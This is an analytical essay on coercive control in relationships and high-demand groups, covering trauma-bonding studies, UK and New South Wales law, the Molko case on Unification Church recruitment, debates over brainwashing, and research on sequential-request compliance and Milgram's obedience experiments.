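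This change would be easier to see in how her partner reacts when she forgets or refuses, because the messages would not show it. A worried partner is relieved to hear that she is safe, while a controlling one punishes her. The same test applies to jealousy, which many people take as a sign of love until it starts to harm them.

Targets of coercive control may be slow to notice it. *An Exploration of Women's Experiences of Emotional Abuse* (Morse, 2003) found that women often became aware of the abuse only near the end of the relationship.

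By then a woman may be strongly attached to the man who mistreats her. In 1981, the psychologists Dutton and Painter proposed an explanation they called traumatic bonding. They thought such an attachment forms when one person has much more power than the other and the abuse is intermittent, with better treatment in between. Gambling is a rough analogy. People keep playing a slot machine through long losing runs because it pays out unpredictably and the next win could always be close. A partner who is sometimes tender gives her a similar reason to keep trying, and his tenderness is more welcome because it brings relief from his cruelty.

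In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* (1993), Dutton and Painter tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. They used interviews and questionnaires to measure the abuse, how intermittent it had been and how power was divided. They also measured each woman's attachment to her former partner, self-esteem and trauma symptoms, and did so again six months later, when attachment had fallen by about 27%. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still were. Intermittency and shifts in power were among the strongest predictors.

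These results fit the theory but do not establish it. The 55% figure is for all three variables together, so it doesn't measure the effect of alternating kindness and cruelty alone. The sample also didn't include women who had left kind partners, so it is hard to tell how much of the lingering attachment was ordinary heartbreak. A woman who still misses a man may also remember more of the good days. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that no theory of these attachments is widely accepted, although observers have also reported them among hostages and trafficking victims.

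Attachment is also only one possible reason for staying. Anderson and Saunders (2003) reviewed several others. They found that women often lack the resources they need, and they consider the fear of greater harm after leaving realistic for many women. A woman who stays because of that fear may have no illusions about her partner.

### Section 76, element by element

In March 2013, the British government redefined domestic violence to include patterns of incidents as well as single ones. SMB's *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021) describes the new offence as a direct response to that change. Under section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015*, the prosecution has to prove that:

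1. the defendant repeatedly or continuously engaged in controlling or coercive behaviour towards another person;
2. the two were "personally connected" at the time;
3. the behaviour had a serious effect on the other person; and
4. the defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

The words "repeatedly or continuously" make the pattern the crime. The Act sets no minimum number of acts and no time limit. Procedures Online's *Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship* advises that a single act is not enough, and neither are acts several years apart, though the acts probably need not follow one another immediately. "Continuously" seems to fit ongoing restrictions. A man who took his wife's bank card in January and still has it in June has restricted her the whole time, even though he may have acted only once.

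The Act does not define "controlling" or "coercive". The Office for National Statistics (ONS) describes controlling behaviour as acts designed to make someone subordinate or dependent, for example by isolating them, exploiting their resources or regulating their daily behaviour. It defines coercive behaviour as a continuing act or pattern of assault, threats, humiliation or other abuse used to harm, punish or frighten.

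To prove a serious effect, the prosecution must show either that the victim feared on at least two occasions that the defendant would use violence against her, or that his behaviour caused her serious alarm or distress that had a substantial adverse effect on her usual day-to-day activities. Even if the defendant didn't realise this, it is enough that he "ought to know" it, meaning that a reasonable person with the same information would.

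Spouses, partners and relatives count as personally connected, as do people who share parental responsibility for a child. The *Serious Crime Act 2015* originally covered former partners only if they still lived together. A wider definition took effect in April 2023, so a man can now commit the offence against a former wife who has moved out (Odysseos, 2023, *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*).

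The offence does not apply to someone with parental responsibility for a victim under sixteen. A person also has a defence if he believed he was acting in the other's best interests and his behaviour was reasonable in all the circumstances. A husband who looks after the bank cards of a wife with dementia might rely on it. The defence does not cover behaviour that made the victim fear violence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

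Section 76 doesn't mention consent, so Clare's agreement to each step would not automatically protect Mark. Her contentment might, because she doesn't fear violence and, although her daily life has changed enormously, she is not alarmed or distressed. This is an odd result if the wrong is a loss of liberty, since the person who has adapted most completely may also have lost the most liberty.

In New South Wales, by contrast, section 54D of the Crimes Act 1900, in force since July 2024, requires proof that the defendant intended to coerce or control a current or former intimate partner. The prosecution must also prove that a reasonable person would think his conduct likely to cause fear of violence or a serious adverse impact on the partner's everyday activities, whether or not it did. The maximum sentence is seven years. Clare's contentment would protect Mark much less there, but he could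 argue that he had only wanted to look after her.

The requirement of intention is closer to Stark's view. Cicchetti's *Understanding Coercive Control* quotes a 2012 work in which Stark calls coercive control a "strategic course of oppressive conduct". An English court can convict a man who had no strategy if he ought to have seen what he was doing to his victim.

### Recorded offences and charges

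Police in England and Wales recorded 56,123 coercive control offences in the year to March 2026, according to the ONS. *Coercive control offences have almost doubled in the past year* (Jacques, 2019) reported 9,053 in the year to March 2018 and 17,616 a year later. The ONS says recent rises may reflect better recognition by the police, so they are not evidence that the behaviour is spreading.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common coercive control is. The national crime survey found that 9.6% of people aged sixteen and over had experienced some kind of domestic abuse in the year to March 2026. But ONS (2025) said in reply to a freedom of information request that it has no single measure of coercive control, because the survey can't capture everything in the legal definition.

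About 6% of the 43,774 coercive control offences recorded in the year to March 2023 led to a charge, according to Glastonbury Nub News. The rate for all crimes with a victim is similarly low. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts it at 7.3% in the latest year, up from 4.6% in the year to March 2022. However, the police closed about four in ten cases in this wider group because they never identified a suspect, which should rarely be a problem when the suspect is the victim's partner.

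The difficulty is probably in proving the pattern and keeping the victim's support. ONS's *Domestic abuse in England and Wales overview* (2026) counts 16,416 prosecutions for domestic abuse of all kinds that ended without a conviction. Nearly half, 7,599, failed for reasons to do with the victim, such as retracting her account or not attending the trial.

### Three hard cases

A couple can live by strict household rules without either partner dominating the other. Two people paying off a debt might pool their wages, ask each other before spending more than twenty pounds, and go out one evening a month. On paper, these rules look much like the ones Mark has for Clare, but they bind both partners, and either can say they have had enough and expect a conversation about it. The case is harder if the rules bind only the wife, because she believes that a husband should decide about money. Stark's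 emphasis on liberty suggests asking whether she could change her mind. If she could stop obeying without fearing his reaction or losing her home, she has accepted an unequal arrangement that she can end. If she couldn't, her original agreement is little evidence that she is free now.

In another couple, Daniel gradually gives up his friends, although his girlfriend never asks him to. If he prefers her company, she has done nothing controlling, even though he may end up as isolated as Clare. But she could also have controlled him without asking, since Biderman's interrogators seldom stated their demands either. If he stopped going to the pub because she turned cold for days whenever he came back, she has taught him a rule without stating it. To tell the two situations apart, it would help to know what would happen if he arranged to see a friend next week.

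Mutual jealousy is a harder case still. Two people read each other's messages, object to each other's friends and quarrel whenever one of them is late. Both have lost some freedom and may be miserable, but coercive control as Stark describes it requires one person to dominate the other, and here the pressure may be roughly equal. They may also look more equal than they are. If only one of them is frightened during the quarrels, or only one cannot afford to leave, the same behaviour limits that person much more. Section 76 does not require one-sided control, so in principle each of them could commit the offence against the other.

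### Criticisms and replies

These cases support the complaint that the law is vague. People should be able to tell in advance whether they are committing a crime, yet section 76 leaves its two main terms undefined. The Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* gives some help with their meaning, and investigators must have regard to it, but it is not a definition in the Act. A better reply to the complaint is that the offence's other elements exclude most ordinary relationships. A couple's strict budget is not criminal unless it has caused fear of violence or serious alarm or distress. Some uncertainty remains, because juries may well disagree about how many acts make a pattern and how much disruption is substantial.

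A second dispute is about gender. In Elezaj's summary, the abusers Stark describes are "almost exclusively males". The crime survey shows a smaller gap between the sexes for domestic abuse in general. In ONS figures for the year to March 2026, 8.6% of women had experienced abuse by a male partner or ex-partner, and 6.0% of men had experienced it from a female one. Dutton, who had helped develop the theory of traumatic bonding from interviews with women, published an article in 2012 called *The case against the role of gender in intimate partner violence*.

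Women's Aid, a charity, replies that such figures count victims but not how often each was abused. It says women are more often abused repeatedly, subjected to coercive control, and seriously hurt or killed. Homicide figures support the last point. In the three years to March 2025, a male partner or ex-partner was the suspect in the killing of 174 women, and a female partner or ex-partner was the suspect in the killing of 34 men. But neither the homicide figures nor the survey measures how many men live under a partner's rules. Stark's "almost exclusively" is therefore a stronger claim than these statistics support. His description of how control works could still be correct, since it doesn't depend on the sex of the person making the rules, and section 76 applies to anyone.

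The police may also mistake the victim for the abuser. A woman who has lived under her partner's rules for two years may be shouting when officers arrive, while he is calm and plausible. Refuge, another charity, told Glastonbury Nub News that the system turns many victims of coercive control into offenders, though it gave no figure. Stark wants the police to look at the whole relationship, which should reveal why she was shouting. But a law about patterns of conduct also gives an abuser a new accusation to make. He can show officers messages in which she asked where he was, and say that she is the controlling one. To check his claim, they would need to find out which of the two was afraid and whose life had become more restricted, which usually takes longer than one visit.

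## Recruitment into high-demand groups

A high-demand group has to attract members before it can control them. Scholars know most about how the Unification Church recruited. Sun Myung Moon founded the church in South Korea in 1954. Its American members, whom outsiders called "Moonies", were at the centre of the dispute over brainwashing in the 1970s and 1980s.

### From first contact to full membership

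In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark observed a small band of Moon's followers on the American West Coast who were trying, mostly without success, to convert other people. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), they proposed that a person became a fully committed member only if she met seven conditions:

1. She felt a strong and lasting tension in her life.
2. She tended to look for religious solutions to her problems, rather than political or psychiatric ones.
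3. She had come to think of herself as a religious seeker.
4. She met the group at a turning point, such as a move or the end of her studies.
5. She formed a close bond with at least one member.
6. She had few close ties outside the group, or those ties had little influence on her.
7. She spent a great deal of time with members, usually by living with them.

Tension, a religious outlook and seeking describe the person before she meets the group, and the other conditions describe what happens when she does. Someone who never had intensive contact with members might say she believed, but she would not give up her job to work for the cause. Lofland and Stark thought friendship was a major reason people converted. People often accepted Moon's teaching because their new friends believed it, and some grew fond of a member well before they found the teaching plausible.

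The model is based on one small group, and many people who are unhappy, religious and new in town never join anything. It is more useful for describing how people joined than for predicting who will join.

By the mid-1970s the church was recruiting on a much larger scale. In 1977 Lofland updated his account and described five phases, which he called picking up, hooking, encapsulating, loving and committing. Members struck up a conversation with a stranger, invited him to dinner, took him somewhere remote where the group filled his time, surrounded him with affection and gradually gave him work to do. In the earlier model, friendship and distance from outsiders mostly came about without planning, but now members arranged both. They may therefore be to blame for a newcomer's isolation if they kept him away from his existing friends, which they would not be if he simply had no friends in the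 city.

### Two recruits in San Francisco

In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), Stanley Mosk, writing for the majority of the California Supreme Court, tells the stories of two people who joined the church in 1979. Because the church had won in the lower courts without a trial, he had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the recruits, and a jury might have read it differently.

David Molko, twenty-seven, had just qualified as a lawyer in Pennsylvania and was visiting San Francisco, unsure what to do next. On 21 January two men approached him at a bus stop and said they lived in an "international community" of people who met in the evenings to discuss important issues. When he asked whether they had a religious connection, they said no. At dinner that night, members kept him apart from the other guests and talked to him constantly. After a lecture on social problems and a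 slide show about a farm at Boonville, a few hours to the north, they told him a van was leaving in a few minutes. He said he had no belongings with him and would rather think about it. They promised to provide everything he needed, and he went.

Molko had expected a rest in the country. Instead, every day consisted of exercises, lectures, group discussions and singing, and a member went with him everywhere, even to the bathroom. On the second day he asked the group's name and whether it belonged to a religious organisation. A member said it was called the "Creative Community Project" and did not belong to one. That evening he told the men who had recruited him that he wanted to go back to the city. They replied that he was free to leave and that a bus would go at three in the morning, but urged him to stay for the important information still to come. He stayed, and when he asked to leave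 again at the end of the week, they talked him into a few more days at another camp.

On Molko's twelfth day, a member told him that he was with the Unification Church. He was confused and angry. She explained that people who had heard bad things about the church tended not to listen if they knew its name first. He agreed to stay and work out his confusion, and spent another five to seven weeks in training. When his parents flew in from Florida, he saw them for only a few hours, always with members present, and refused to go home with them even briefly. By then the church had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. In April he gave the church $6,000, and around the same time he became a formal member. Church leaders wanted him to qualify as a lawyer in California and promised to pay for his bar exam course. As he left the last session of the exam, "deprogrammers" hired by his parents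 seized him. They spent three days trying to talk him out of his beliefs, and he left the church.

Tracy Leal was nineteen and changing buses in San Francisco when two members of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") started talking to her. She told them she didn't want to get involved if they were a religious group. They answered that their members "all came from different religious backgrounds", which may have been true but was plainly meant to mislead her. At the group's camp in Boonville, she asked whether they were Moonies, and a director said they were not. She learned that they were Moonies twenty-two days after the first conversation.

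Molko agreed one step at a time, first to dinner, then to a trip, then to a few more days, and then to a few more. The requests were mostly clear about what he would be doing. He knew he was agreeing to another week of lectures, but he didn't know who was asking or what the lectures were for. Each agreement may also have made the next more likely, a question that the experiments on compliance address.

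### Why the name mattered

Both recruits sued for fraud. They had to show that the church had knowingly misled them to influence them, that they had justifiably relied on what it told them, and that they had suffered harm as a result. For the sake of argument, the church conceded that its members had knowingly lied about who they were. It argued that Molko and Leal had both learned its name before they formally joined, so they could not have joined because of the lie. The recruits replied that by then the indoctrination had left them unable to refuse.

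In an earlier case, *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), parents asked for legal control over their adult children to have them deprogrammed, and a California court refused. To decide whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed the children, the court would have had to investigate the faith, which the US Constitution forbids. The church argued that the same principle protected it from Molko and Leal's claims.

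Mosk disagreed. Molko and Leal were suing over their own past, and they said their beliefs had been sincere at the time. They objected to the practice of hiding the church's identity to bring outsiders into a highly structured environment, and did not ask anyone to rule on whether Moon was the Messiah. Mosk considered that practice conduct, which the state may regulate. A jury can decide whether a recruiter lied at a bus stop without considering doctrine.

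According to the recruits, the lie had a religious motive, because a church teaching called "Heavenly Deception" permitted it. The court therefore had to weigh the burden on the church against the state's interest. It judged the burden slight, because the church could still preach, live communally and recruit openly, and would lose only people who would have stayed away if they had known its name. The state had a strong interest in protecting individuals and their families. But Mosk's warning that many people emerge from coercive persuasion with serious psychiatric disorders rested largely on a law review article and went further than the evidence in the case.

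His comparison with a monastery is more persuasive. A novice may also get up early, hear the same teaching every day and see little of her old friends, but she knows she is entering a monastery. The same routine can therefore be acceptable for someone who chose it knowingly and wrong for someone tricked into it.

The court held only that Molko and Leal were entitled to a trial on the question of brainwashing. It noted that experts disagreed about whether brainwashing exists, and did not find that the church had brainwashed anyone. It also rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. She had been physically free to leave but had come to believe that her family would be damned if she did, and the court treated threats of divine punishment as protected religious speech. The vote was six to one. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the US Supreme Court then turned down the church's appeal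 without comment.

Justice Carl Anderson, in dissent, thought the deception no longer mattered. He pointed out that Molko had complained about the lectures, threatened to hit a member who was following him, and still doubted that Moon was the Messiah after weeks of teaching. Leal had found the group loving and wanted its approval. In his view, both had thought about their situation and decided to stay, and a convert who can affirm a belief after discovering the deception has made the belief her own.

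This is a strong argument about what happened after the twelfth day. If Molko could still think for himself then, it is hard to blame his gift in April on a lie told in January. But he has a complaint about the first twelve days even if nobody ever controlled his mind, because he asked twice whether the group was religious and the members kept him there by giving him a false answer.

### Lifton and Singer on the environment

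The theory behind the lawsuit came from research on China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had undergone Communist "thought reform", which for some took place in prison. In a 1961 book he described eight features of the environments that produced it. The authorities controlled all communication and staged experiences that seemed spontaneous. They demanded purity and confession, treated their doctrine as beyond question, and reduced complicated matters to stock phrases. They also put the doctrine above a person's own experience and claimed the right to decide who deserved to exist.

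Margaret Singer, the psychologist who examined Molko and Leal for their lawyers, later reduced the process to six conditions. The group:

1. keeps the person unaware that it has a plan to change her and is carrying it out one step at a time;
2. controls her time and surroundings;
3. makes her feel powerless and dependent;
4. discourages her old behaviour and attitudes;
5. rewards new ones; and
6. allows no real criticism of its beliefs.

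Boonville clearly satisfied some of these. The members hid their purpose, filled the recruits' days, and rewarded enthusiasm with affection. It's less clear that they made Molko feel powerless in the first week, when he was still threatening to hit someone.

Neither list shows how often such an environment changes people. Army training meets several of Singer's conditions, yet most recruits keep their politics and religion. Many of Lifton's subjects had also been prisoners, whereas Molko could have left on the 3 a.m. bus. Critics of the brainwashing theory have emphasized this difference, and two later theories are attempts to explain why people stay in a group when no one physically stops them from leaving.

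### Exit costs and bounded choice

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that scholars had been looking for brainwashing at the wrong time. In his view, people join these groups for ordinary reasons, and control operates mainly afterwards, by raising exit costs, which are what a person would lose by leaving. In simplified form, a member leaves only if

value of life outside − exit costs > value of life inside

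Suppose a member rates her life in the group at 4 and the life she could have elsewhere at 10. If leaving would bring losses she rates at 2, she leaves, because 8 is more than 4. If the group raises those losses to 7, she stays, because 3 is less than 4. Her life in the group hasn't improved, and she may still think she would be happier elsewhere.

Leaving became harder for Molko in this way. In January, it meant an uncomfortable bus ride. By April, he had given the church $6,000, his home and friends were in the church, his professional plans depended on it, and he had learned to see his parents as enemies. Some of these obstacles were practical, and others existed only because of what he now believed. Zablocki was particularly interested in the second kind, because a group can create it without locks or threats of violence.

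Marriages and careers also become hard to leave, and people don't consider them wrong for that reason. It is more troubling when a group deliberately makes leaving harder in order to keep people who would otherwise go.

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who had spent about ten years in a small radical left-wing party, gives a different explanation in *Bounded Choice* (2004). She drew on the economist Herbert Simon's view that people choose sensibly but with limited information and limited time to think. According to Lalich, a committed member also chooses sensibly, but only among the options that the group's beliefs leave open. Molko's refusal to visit his parents, which looks bizarre from outside, was the obvious choice if he believed that Satan was using them to tempt him.

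The two theories describe different people. Zablocki's member may long to leave but stay because the consequences would be more than she could bear, which limits her freedom to refuse. In Lalich's theory, the member may never seriously consider leaving. She will sincerely say that she wants to be there, so a friend's offer of a spare room would not address the problem.

Everyone chooses within a set of beliefs, so Lalich has to distinguish a cult member from, for example, a devout Catholic who never seriously considers leaving the Church. Her distinction depends on how the group treats doubt. *Characteristics Associated with Cultic Groups* (Lalich, 2025) lists warning signs that include discouraging or punishing dissent, inducing guilt, and requiring members to cut ties with family and friends. A belief that survives only because the group punishes questions about it limits a person's options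 in a way that most religious belief does not. Lalich warns that the list is not a diagnostic checklist and that groups lie on a continuum from fairly benign to dangerous. This is sensible, but it means that the theory can't establish where on the continuum a member's choice stops being their own.

### How many people joined, and how many left

The best evidence against brainwashing comes from counting how many potential recruits join and stay. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, spent years studying the Unification Church and published *The Making of a Moonie* in 1984. She followed 1,017 people who had attended the church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% did not join, and most who joined had left of their own accord within two years. The church therefore kept fewer than one in twenty of its guests, even though they had been interested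 enough to come for a weekend. Barker also found little sign that the most suggestible guests were the ones who joined.

The workshops failed to recruit nine in ten people, so their techniques were not irresistible. The departures are just as damaging to the theory, because members who had lost the power to decide for themselves could hardly have left in such numbers. Barker concluded that the workshops influenced people who were already disposed to like what the church offered, and that these people could and did say no.

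Her figures do less to undermine other accounts of what was wrong with the recruitment. If recruiters deceived people, those who joined were still wronged, even if most people didn't join. Her figures also come from London, and the recruiters at Boonville in California were notorious for hiding the church's name, so the rate at which people joined there may have been different. The early departures are roughly what Zablocki would expect, since exit costs take time to build up. His theory is about the few who stay for years, and a count of workshop guests reveals little about them.

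Psychologists disagreed too. In February 1987 the American Psychological Association (1987), or APA, joined Barker and other scholars in a brief to the court in *Molko* that attacked the scientific basis of the brainwashing claim. It later withdrew from the brief. Meanwhile, an APA task force under Singer had written a report claiming that what it called deceptive and indirect techniques of persuasion and control had seriously harmed thousands of people and their families. In May 1987 the APA board responsible for the task force refused to accept the report, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

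The board rejected one report but declined to rule on whether the theory was valid, and the APA had just withdrawn its support for the brief by the theory's opponents. Those opponents often cite the board's decision as the moment when psychology rejected brainwashing. The decision was a serious defeat for Singer, and in 1990 a federal court in California refused to let her testify about thought reform in a criminal case.

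More recent research mostly supports Barker. An essay published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, draws on nearly two decades of work on minority religions. It reports that joiners are often attracted by a message about improving the world, and that turnover is high. After a honeymoon period, converts discover that they had not heard everything at the start, and some leave. Leaving is harder for those who by then have a spouse, children or a home in the group, or have fallen out with everyone they used to know, but some of them still go. According to the essay, real cases of coercive control are rare compared with stories of mind control, which former members may adopt afterwards to make sense of what happened. It gives no figures for this comparison. How far to trust the accounts of former members, or of people who stayed, is a separate problem.

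Barker's side is right that no known technique can reliably turn strangers into believers, and that most people who meet these groups refuse or soon leave. Her critics can still point out that some recruiters lied and that leaving becomes harder over time, both of which can happen without anyone losing control of her mind. Psychiatric Times' *Responding to Authoritarian Cults and Extreme Exploitations* (2022) says that the great majority of members are on the fringe and don't go through the full indoctrination, although its lead author, who belonged to Moon's organisation from 1974 to 1976, still defends the idea of mind control.

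### From brainwashing to coercive control

Judges often threw out cases that former members based on theories of brainwashing. Psychiatric Times describes how the lawyer Alan Scheflin turned instead to undue influence, an old doctrine that lets a court undo a gift or contract when one person has exploited another's trust. Molko had used it to try to recover his $6,000. The doctrine works well for recovering money, but it can't restore the years someone spent selling flowers.

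Many campaigners now prefer to talk about coercive control. The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) takes the British government's definition of controlling behaviour, which was written for couples and families, and applies it to groups. The definition includes isolating people and depriving them of "the means needed for independence, resistance and escape". The charity says its survey found such conduct to be routine in high-control groups, but it campaigns on the issue, and a survey about abuse tends to attract people who have suffered it.

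Coercive control has some advantages over brainwashing as a concept. A court can find out who holds a member's bank card, or what happened to the last person who left, without deciding whether anyone's faith is genuine. The concept also fits Zablocki's theory, since most of the conduct in the definition makes leaving harder. But it doesn't explain recruitment. During Molko's first week at Boonville, nobody took his money or threatened him, and he stayed because people were kind to him and lied about who they were. In England, the section 76 offence is also limited to people who are "personally connected", which a leader and a follower usually are not.

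Surveys of former members are more informative about life inside these groups than about how people join them. Psychiatric Times' *Putting the New Framework Into Practice* describes the sample for a study of the BITE model, which sorts a group's methods into control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Around 60% of the respondents had been born or raised in a high-control organisation. Those respondents' experiences can't show whether recruiters can change the mind of an adult like Molko.

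### The Victorian inquiry

The Victorian parliamentary inquiry received 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire. *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (Parliament of Victoria, 2025) reports that 38% of respondents said they became involved through a friend or relative, which is consistent with Lofland and Stark's findings. Pressure to stay or fear of punishment for leaving was reported by 81.7%, and isolation from family and friends by 77.9%. Because respondents chose to answer a questionnaire about harmful groups, these percentages are weak evidence about the average member of a new religion and no evidence about the 90% in Barker's study who went home.

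According to the committee's final report, Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), recruitment is gradual and deliberate, and most of those who described their own experience had not realised they were being recruited. The committee thinks concealment distinguishes these groups from sincere ones that recruit openly. It offers three signs of a genuine and safe group: people join voluntarily and know what they are joining, they can express doubt without punishment, and they can leave without losing their family, friends, money or safety. On the facts in *Molko*, the Unification Church of 1979 fails the test of informed joining. The other two signs are harder to apply, because Molko voiced his doubts to members and stayed on good terms with them, and he was free to leave at first, though less so as the weeks passed.

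The Parliament of Victoria reported during the hearings that some people had urged the committee to extend the law on domestic coercive control, which they saw as a ready-made template. The committee decided not to. In a group, several people may share authority and ordinary members enforce the rules on one another, so a law designed for couples could easily treat victims as perpetrators. The members who lied to Molko, for example, had presumably once been recruits themselves.

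The committee instead recommended a separate offence. It wants the state's law reform commission to work out the details by July 2028 and parliament to legislate by February 2029. Prosecutors would have to prove a sustained pattern of conduct, and that the accused intended it to coerce or control the victim, or knew or ought to have known that it would. The commission would also have to consider a high threshold, requiring control pervasive enough to suppress the person's capacity to live, think or act independently of the group. The government has six months after the report is tabled to respond, according to the Parliament of Victoria.

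The committee's proposal says that acts that are not crimes individually may together amount to one, so a course of conduct can be unacceptable even if each step is acceptable. It also says that apparent consent should be no defence when the coercive conditions produced it. In the committee's view, someone in Clare's position did not really consent.

That second claim will be hard to apply. Molko and Leal had left the church by the time they sued, and they said its methods had taken away their ability to choose. If the police charged the leader of a group and a current member testified that she was happy there and had never wanted to leave, the court would have to decide whether coercion had produced her contentment. That is very close to the question the judges in *Katz* thought no court should ask. Evidence of the group's conduct would help, especially if the group had lied to her when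 she joined or punished others for leaving. If it had done neither, the prosecution would have little to rely on except the strangeness of her beliefs.

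## How small steps win agreement

David Molko may have had a separate reason for each thing he agreed to, or agreeing to dinner may itself have made him more likely to agree to the trip to Boonville. Psychologists have tested the second idea since the 1960s, usually by making the same large request of two groups of people after making a smaller request of only one group.

### Two-step experiments

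For *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned American housewives to ask whether several men could come into their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of the women who heard only this request agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap in an earlier call.

Actually doing the small favour seems to have been important. To test whether it was enough for the caller to be less of a stranger, Freedman and Fraser used the first call to a third group only to introduce the organisation, and 28% of those women later agreed to the visit. A fourth group said they would answer the soap questions, but the caller never asked them, and 33% agreed to the visit. Neither figure was significantly higher than 22%.

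In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to have a large billboard about careful driving in their front yards. Only 4 of 24 agreed when this was the first request. Two weeks earlier, someone else had asked another 25 homeowners to display a small sign about safe driving, and 19 of them agreed to the billboard. Just under half agreed to it when the earlier request was for a signature instead of a sign, or was about keeping California beautiful. Freedman and Fraser named the technique "foot-in-the-door". They thought people who had done a small favour came to see themselves as people who support good causes.

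A requester can also get a person's agreement first and make the request more demanding afterwards, which salespeople call throwing a low-ball. Robert Cialdini and three colleagues tested this in 1978 by inviting students to take part in a psychology experiment. When the researchers said at the outset that it would begin at seven in the morning, 24% of the students turned up, compared with 53% when they mentioned the hour only after a student had agreed. The low-ball also did better in two more experiments in the same paper, by 60% to 20% and by 60% to 31%.

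*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 studies of the tactic. On average, 53.7% of people agreed to the worse terms after a low-ball, compared with 32.6% of those who heard those terms from the start. Roughly speaking, the tactic made the difference for 21 of every 100 people.

The low-ball seems to work partly because people feel they owe something to the person they said yes to. In two studies by Burger and Petty, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms. Mark made all his requests himself, so Clare may have felt a similar obligation.

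Cialdini and colleagues also found that the tactic worked only when people were free to turn down the first offer. Clare's free agreement to the early steps is therefore poor evidence that nobody was steering her, because the tactic depends on the first agreement being free.

### How large the effects are

The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) found that the foot-in-the-door effect was small even under the best conditions, with a correlation of 0.17 between receiving the small request first and complying with the large one. If about half of all participants complied, roughly 58% of those who had received the small request would have done so, compared with 42% of the others. The effect also depended on the request being for a good cause. That may help a group that says it is working to improve the world, but it makes the experiments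 weak evidence of what happens when a man asks his girlfriend to stop phoning her sister.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the original result. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes a direct replication in Ukraine and Poland. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. No other study has found an effect as large as Freedman and Fraser's.

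*The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* reviews 52 experiments on a related tactic, in which the requester reminds people that they can refuse. The average effect was 0.44 of a standard deviation, but in the seven studies with a low risk of bias it was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. If studies of small first requests have similar flaws, the true effect of those requests could also be smaller than the published average.

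A small first step can even make people do less. Someone who has worn a charity's ribbon may feel that she has done her part. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts this possibility with the foot-in-the-door effect. Psychologists have also studied moral licensing, in which a good deed makes people feel entitled to behave less well afterwards. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* cites a recent meta-analysis that put this effect at 0.11 of a standard deviation, so it is small too.

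Starting with a small request and building up doesn't seem to win much more agreement than starting too high and backing down. In the "door-in-the-face" technique, the requester asks for something so large that most people refuse, and then asks for what he really wants. Dillard and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 for this technique, almost the same as for foot-in-the-door. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports correlations of 0.14 for saying yes and 0.08 for doing what was asked. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, published by SPSP, an American society of psychologists, describes a successful direct replication.

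### Longer sequences

Most of these experiments have two steps, while Clare agreed to at least six. The most famous experiment with a long sequence is Stanley Milgram's, from the 1960s. He told each participant to give another person an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The other person was an actor who received no shocks. According to W. W. Norton's *Obedience to Authority*, the machine had thirty levels, with labels running from "slight shock" to "danger: severe shock" and finally "XXX". Each level was 15 volts above the one before, up to 450.

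In one version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts, according to Smith (2017), in *New Milgram replication in Poland finds 90 per cent of participants willing*. But the rate varied greatly between versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions, with 740 participants in all, and found that 43.6% reached 450 volts.

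The psychologist Steven Gilbert suggested in 1981 that Milgram had used the foot-in-the-door technique many times over. A participant who has just given 150 volts will find it hard to explain why 165 is unacceptable. To test this, researchers would have to ask some people for a severe shock straight away and see whether more of them refused. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb have run such studies, but they say in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* that nobody has yet demonstrated Gilbert's explanation empirically.

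The 15-volt steps also can't explain why obedience varied so much, because they were the same in all 21 versions. Haslam and colleagues linked the variation to eight other factors, including how close the participant was to the learner, how far away the experimenter was, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey. The small steps may still have made obedience easier in every version.

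Having to refuse the experimenter to his face was probably a large part of why participants found it hard to stop. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, cite an analysis of Milgram's results that compared versions in which participants had to confront the experimenter to stop with versions in which they did not. On average, 54.6% continued to the end when they had to confront him, and 11.3% when they did not. Many participants seem to have wanted to stop but dreaded causing a scene. Clare also couldn't refuse Mark without an awkward conversation, which would have become more awkward once she lived with him.

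Other experiments show how much the setting matters. Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened version with ten switches, ending at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 people in the standard condition pressed them all. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that, in work with real shocks, only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed orders. Yet in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, between 62% and 75% of participants, depending on the group and the task, refused to give a shock in at least a tenth of trials. None of these figures measures how obedient people are in general.

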